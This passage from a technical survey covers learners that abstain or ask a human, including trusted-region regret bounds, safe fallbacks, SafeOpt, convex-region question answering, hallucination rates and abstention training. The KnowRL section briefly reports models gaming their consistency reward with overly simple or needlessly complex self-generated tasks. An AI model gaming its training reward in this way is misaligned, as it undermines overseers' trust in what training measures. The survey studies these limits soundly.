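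3. The number of trusted cubes is of order (ln T/w)^n.
4. Where the average reward is close to zero, the learner may never stop, but each commitment loses only an amount proportional to w.
5. Outside the trusted cubes, the learner misses a reward of at most 1 per round.

Smaller cubes reduce the losses in step 4 but take more commitments to explore. The chosen width balances the two, and expected regret is at most of order

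(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

Step 1 shows why the trusted region matters. For the noisy KWIK learner, no failure probability above zero was small enough if the loss from a failed run was unbounded. Here the learner bounds that loss by not acting far from the origin.

The second term counts the far-out inputs. The table shows how large it is in a million rounds, where ln T is 13.8.

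| Distribution of inputs | Share at a distance of 13.8 or more | Limit on reward missed there |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with variance 5 | less than one in a billion | less than 0.001 |
| Exponential tail, P(‖x‖ ≥ R) = e^(−R/2) | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Cauchy | 4.6% | 46,000 |
| Every input at distance T | 100% | 1,000,000 |

For any fixed distribution, this share goes to zero as T grows, so regret is sublinear. A larger trusted region can help if the designer knows that the tails are heavy. With Cauchy inputs and a radius of T^(1/4), or 31.6, the last column falls from 46,000 to about 20,000, but the largest possible loss from one commitment rises from about 13.8L to 31.6L.

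The first term is the weaker part of the guarantee. A learner that always abstains has regret at most T. Even if we ignore its constants, the first term falls below T only after about 25 million rounds when n = 1, and after about 10^20 rounds when n = 2.

### Simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran small simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, in which each input was a single number. The inputs came from either a Gaussian distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution with scale 1. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|, and the noise had variance 1. They ran every algorithm ten times on each of the four combinations of distribution and reward.

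They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that also divides the inputs into intervals but explores them without regard to distance. The expected regret of the two fixed strategies over 500,000 rounds follows from the design:

| Reward for committing | Inputs | Always abstain | Always commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either | 500,000 | 0 |
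| 1 − \|x\| | Gaussian | about 88,000 | about 480,000 |
| 1 − \|x\| | Cauchy | about 140,000 | infinite |

Lipschitz UCB1 did well in three of the four combinations. With Gaussian inputs, its incautious exploration did little harm because extreme inputs were very rare. In the fourth combination, Cauchy inputs with the reward 1 − |x|, its regret was enormous. The most distant of 500,000 Cauchy inputs is typically about 460,000 from the centre, so committing on that one input loses over three times as much as abstaining in every round.

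The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. When the reward was 1 − |x|, the number of intervals it had ruled out rose quickly at first and then levelled off. These simulations only illustrate the theory, since the rewards satisfied its assumptions exactly. Liaw and Plaut also found no existing risk-sensitive algorithm that they could fairly compare with theirs.

### Affordable is not the same as safe

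The trusted region is much larger than the region where committing is known to be harmless. If the reward at the origin is 1 and L = 1, committing is certain to be harmless only within a distance of 1. In a million-round run, the learner will still commit to the first input that arrives at a distance of 10, where it might lose 9.

The radius ln T also doesn't depend on L. If L is 1,000, the learner trusts the same inputs, and one commitment can lose up to about 13,800. This is consistent with the regret bound, which is proportional to L + σ² and only guarantees that regret will be small compared with T in a long enough run. If the reward can drop suddenly, as when a reactor explodes above some temperature, no finite L exists, so this limit on losses no longer applies.

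A longer run makes this learner less cautious, because its trusted region grows. Plaut and colleagues' mentor-based learner does the opposite, requiring closer matches when it plans for a longer run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length T. A loss of a million is ruinous over a million rounds but negligible over a trillion. That suits a company that can earn back its losses, but running the plant for longer cannot make up for a death. Liaw and Plaut suggest that traps may be a better model of such errors.

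The assumption of independent inputs matters less for the worst case. If conditions at the plant drift from normal, the learner may abstain far more often and miss rewards, but the limit on the loss from a single commitment still holds.

### Safe fallbacks with a known margin

Other methods also give the learner a safe option, but they assume a limit on how bad any outcome can be instead of a limit on how fast rewards change. They also require knowing how much room the safe option leaves.

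In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that wants to try new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Suppose the current design earns 0.5 per round on average, and any design earns between 0 and 1. The company's average so far must then never fall below 0.45 per round. Each round with the current design adds 0.05 to its reserve, and a round with a design that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so the company needs nine rounds with the current design before it can risk one experiment. If an experiment could lose 1,000, the company would need about 20,000 such rounds first. If an experiment could lose any amount, no reserve would be enough.

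Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues apply a similar idea to Markov decision processes in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024). The agent knows a safe policy, such as doing nothing, and mixes it with exploration. Let an episode have a harm of at most C, let the permitted average be a, and let the safe policy's average be b. In the first episode, the agent follows the safe policy with probability

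(C − a)/(C − b).

With C = 10, a = 2 and b = 1, this is 8/9. If the other policy does the maximum harm, the average is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 2, the permitted amount. With C = 1,000, the agent can explore in only one episode in 999. If C has no limit, or if the safe policy has no margin (b = a), the agent can't explore at all. The agent explores more as its estimates improve.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, have the agent follow only the safe policy at first. Once its estimates are good enough, it chooses among the policies that would meet the limit even under pessimistic estimates of harm. The main term of their regret bound is inversely proportional to the margin, so halving the margin doubles that term. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, say the learner must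 know a strictly safe strategy in advance, and report that this dependence on the margin can't be improved.

These three methods limit only the average harm. In the example with C = 10, one exploratory episode can cause five times the permitted average without breaking the rule.

### Extending the safe region step by step

*Safe Bayesian optimization* is stricter. While the learner searches for a machine's best setting, every setting it tries must score above a threshold. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes how the SafeOpt algorithm starts from settings known to be safe and uses a known Lipschitz constant L to identify other safe settings.

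Suppose the score at setting 0 is 1, the threshold is 0, L = 1 and there is no noise. Every setting within a distance of 1 must be safe. If the learner tries 0.9 and observes a score of 0.8, every setting up to 1.7 must also be safe. The learner can proceed like this without ever scoring below the threshold, however bad the settings beyond may be. But it can't cross a dangerous gap to reach a better setting on the other side. This learner also chooses which settings to try, while the learner at the chemical plant must handle whatever conditions arise. Liaw and Plaut suggest a similar extension of their method, in which the trusted region would grow around cubes where committing has proved beneficial.

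SafeOpt also needs a limit on a more abstract measure of the function's complexity, which is very hard to derive from practical knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues found that all the implementations they knew of used rules of thumb instead and so lost their safety guarantees. They proposed a variant whose safety depends only on L and a limit on the noise. If the noise in the example is at most 0.1, an observed score of 0.8 guarantees only that the true score is at least 0.7, so the safe region ends at 1.6.

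According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), designers can get L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate as the measure it replaces. If the true L in the example is 2, the score at 0.9 may be as low as −0.8, and the learner can't find this out by testing setting 0 again.

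## What would a real system need, and do present models meet the conditions?

In a real system, a learner can meet the requirement never to be wrong only if its hypothesis class contains the truth and a computer can tell when the surviving hypotheses disagree. Abstaining must also do no harm, and somebody must have time to answer when the learner abstains. Two AI safety research agendas discussed parts of this problem in 2016.

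### KWIK learning in AI safety

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, wanted guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Their 2016 paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, covers eight research topics. One is *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means detecting when the training data don't determine how to classify a new case, and then asking a person.

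They illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training pictures, all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American ones were under cloud, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his laboratory. A classifier seemed to recognize types of bugs on microscope slides, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

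A KWIK learner whose possible rules included both "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" would abstain on a bright picture of an American tank. Taylor and colleagues liked the KWIK framework because it limits the number of questions, can rule out critical errors and doesn't need inputs to be independent draws from one distribution. They compared it with conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. They considered that guarantee too weak where a single error could be very harmful.

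But they doubted that KWIK learning was ready for highly capable systems. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite ones and linear functions of few variables, and the class had to contain the true function. The agnostic version by Szita and Szepesvári relaxes that requirement, but even for linear functions, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

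*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, cites KWIK learning only in passing, among methods that assume the true model is one of those the learner considers, and objects that this assumption often fails in practice. The paper aims for a system that often performs well on unfamiliar inputs and can detect when it doesn't. It sees some promise in models that specify less. For example, a designer might assume that the average output is a linear function of the input, but nothing else about the noise. The data can then identify the right weights even if the distribution of inputs changes later.

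### A class that contains the truth

In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, Jessica Taylor argues that the real universe won't be in any learner's hypothesis class, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes a similar point about the class of all computer programs. With finite data, a learner can only choose among programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes nature may be longer.

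A designer can make the class larger, but then the learner has to abstain more. Suppose a neural network has eight billion weights of 16 bits each, and different settings of the weights produce 2^1,000,000,000 different yes-or-no rules. This assumption is modest, since it uses less than 1% of the bits. Hanneke's lower bound then implies that an adversary can make a learner that must never be wrong abstain at least a billion times.

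Taylor's talk proposes a weaker condition, the *grain of truth*. The system has a prior Q over possible labelling rules, and there is an unknown better prior P. For some number k, every rule f must satisfy

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

An event that has probability q under Q then has probability at most kq under P. If k is 1,000, a designer who wants at most a 1% risk of catastrophe needs the risk under the system's own prior to be at most 0.001%. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a learner could avoid catastrophe under this condition in some cases. But a designer who doesn't know P can't calculate k, just as designers can't calculate the prior probability that Cohen and Hutter's guarantee depends on.

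### A disagreement test that a computer can run

The enumeration algorithm compares every surviving hypothesis, which is impossible for a large neural network. Comparing a few models that fit the data, such as the four in the diagram in Taylor's talk, takes less computation. But if 1% of the surviving models disagree with the rest about a new input, four models drawn at random will all agree 96% of the time, and the system will then answer when it should have abstained.

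In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) found a fast and safe test for one kind of class. They study a system that answers users' questions. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of d numbers that places questions with similar meanings close together. The system then either picks one of N stored answers or asks an expert, and it learns the right answer only if it asks. The questions that share a right answer must form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two points in the region is also in the region.

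The cautious learner stores each question the expert has answered. It answers a new question itself only if the question is a weighted average of stored questions that all have the same answer. Suppose the expert has given the same answer to questions at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A question at (1, 1) equals half of the first plus a quarter of each of the others, so it must have that answer too. A question at (3, 3) lies outside the triangle formed by the stored questions, so the learner asks the expert. The learner can check for suitable weights by linear programming, in time polynomial in d and the number of stored questions.

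The test sometimes abstains unnecessarily. Suppose there are only two answers, and the expert has given answer A at position 0 on a line and answer B at position 1. A question at position 2 can't have answer A, because A's region would then include position 1, so it must have answer B. The learner still asks the expert, because it checks each answer's stored questions separately.

If the regions are convex and the expert is right, the learner never makes a mistake, but how often it calls the expert depends on how the questions are distributed. If they are drawn independently from a distribution that covers the whole space without extreme peaks or gaps, the expected number of calls over T rounds grows at most as (ln T)^d, where d is the dimension of the space. For d = 1 and N possible answers, the bound is 2N ln(T + 1), or about 85 calls for five answers and 5,000 rounds. If an adversary chooses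 the questions, no algorithm can keep its total loss from growing in proportion to T.

Réveillard and colleagues also tested a bolder learner, which answers whenever a question is sufficiently closer to one answer's stored region than to any other. The table shows simulations with five answers, 5,000 rounds and evenly spread questions, and leaves out the calls made before every answer had appeared once. The bolder learner uses the threshold that worked best when a wrong answer was 5.5 times as bad as a call.

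| Numbers per question (d) | Cautious learner, expert calls | Bolder learner, expert calls | Bolder learner, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,476 | 722 | 12 |
| 10 | 4,725 | 1,517 | 196 |
| 50 | 4,981 | 4,569 | 35 |

The cautious learner never gave a wrong answer, but with ten numbers per question it called for help on almost every question. On those questions, the bolder learner made about 16 fewer calls for each wrong answer it gave, so it is better only if a wrong answer is less than about 16 times as bad as a call.

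The cautious learner did no better when the problem was easy. In another simulation with d = 50, the questions formed tight clusters, one for each answer. The bolder learner could answer every question correctly without any further calls, but the cautious learner still asked about nearly all of them because it could not prove the answers.

Real embeddings are much longer. Réveillard and colleagues used embeddings of up to 4,096 numbers for 6,262 Quora questions in 1,103 groups. At that length, the stored regions fill a negligible part of the space. With its best threshold, the bolder learner had a regret of 836, compared with 12,524 for asking every time, but it has no guarantee against mistakes.

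### When stopping is dangerous

For a vehicle in traffic, abstaining can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Suppose an automated car on a motorway meets an object it can't classify and asks a remote operator, who takes ten seconds to answer. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 300 metres in that time. If it stops in its lane instead, the driver behind may hit it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that asking may not be an option when time is short, and that a system needs something safe to do while it waits for human oversight.

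A KWIK bound limits the number of abstentions but not the harm each one does. Suppose a self-driving car abstains by stopping, and each stop has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a collision. Over 1,000 stops, the chance of at least one collision is about 10%. If the harm from a collision has no maximum, the car's expected loss has no limit, even if it never misclassifies anything.

Designers can sometimes make abstention safe in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes reachability analysis, which checks that a known cautious policy can always bring the system back to a safe region. It also gives the example of a quadcopter that explores only well above the ground, where a person or another program has time to rescue it. A car could drive slowly enough in fog to stop within the distance it can see, and stay close to a hard shoulder. It has to take these precautions before it meets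 the unfamiliar object. The precautions also depend on a model of the road and the other drivers, and that model can be wrong.

### The cost of an answer

Even when waiting is safe, getting answers from people takes time and money. Suppose an AI service handles a billion questions a day and passes 1% of them to people, who spend one minute on each question. The service would need about 21,000 people working eight hours a day.

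Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, reduce this burden by permitting some mistakes. Patients arrive one at a time, each with features such as temperature and blood oxygen. The hospital can test a patient, which reveals whether they have the disease, or predict the result without a test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of patients misclassified so far must never exceed α.

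They assume that patients are independent draws from one distribution and that the disease follows a logistic model. A weighted sum z of the features then determines the probability of disease, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the hospital knows z and predicts the more likely outcome, it is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|).

Their algorithm, SCOUT, estimates the weights and tests every patient whose estimated |z| is below a threshold, which it raises to allow for errors in the estimates. Over T patients, SCOUT needs on the order of √T more tests than a threshold rule based on the true weights and distribution. In simulations by Baharav and colleagues with two or eight features and α at 5% or 10%, SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and approached it without exceeding it.

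The low error rate comes from testing most patients. In this model |z| never exceeds 1, so each prediction without a test has at least a 27% chance of being wrong. To keep errors to 5% of all patients, even a hospital that knew the true weights would have to test at least 81% of them on average. To make no errors, it would have to test everyone. The error limit also counts a missed case the same as a false alarm, although Baharav and colleagues suggest separate limits as an extension.

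### How often language models guess

A language model can output "I don't know", but this is a learned response, and the model may fail to give it when it should. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals.

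Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The first rate below comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
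|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

To work out what share of all questions a model gets wrong, we need both these rates and the index, which Artificial Analysis puts at 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. The figures imply that Opus answers about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Carbon answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declines about 37%.

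A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer took off ten points instead of one, Carbon would score about 13 and Opus about −108. With a penalty above about 13 points, Carbon would also score less than a program that never answers, which would get zero.

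Scores have improved quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, when the best models scored only slightly above zero. But even a perfect score on all 6,000 questions wouldn't show that a model never errs, as with the random checks on the hospital's triage program.

### Training models to abstain

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to improve how well two small language models recognize their own limits. The method repeats three steps:

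1. The model generates tasks that it classifies as feasible or infeasible for itself.
2. It then classifies each task again, eight times.
3. The reward is the share of those eight answers that agree with the majority, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more of it.

A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times earns the full reward, so the method trains consistency rather than accuracy. The models also learned to earn rewards with tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, until Kale and Dhami filtered out such tasks.

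In the main test, a model generated a task from a classification and then classified the task itself. After 30 rounds of training, the rate at which the two classifications matched rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, so both models were still inconsistent more than half the time. Both also improved on a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions.

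Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, proves guarantees for systems that can abstain for a fixed penalty or pass a case to an expert, which may be a larger model. The work cites the false statements of language models as a motivation. The true loss is hard to minimize directly, so training minimizes an easier substitute. Mao proves that a system close to the best possible result on the substitute is also close on the true loss. This limits the average loss under a penalty chosen in advance. The experiments on abstention used image datasets.

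Baharav and colleagues point to another kind of guarantee, "probably approximately correct labels", which Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic proposed in 2025. An AI model labels a data set and gives each label an uncertainty score, and the method uses these scores to keep the share of wrong labels below a chosen limit with high probability. Such a guarantee can cover a language model's answers only as a group. With a limit of 1%, a million labels may still include 10,000 wrong ones, and the guarantee does not identify them.
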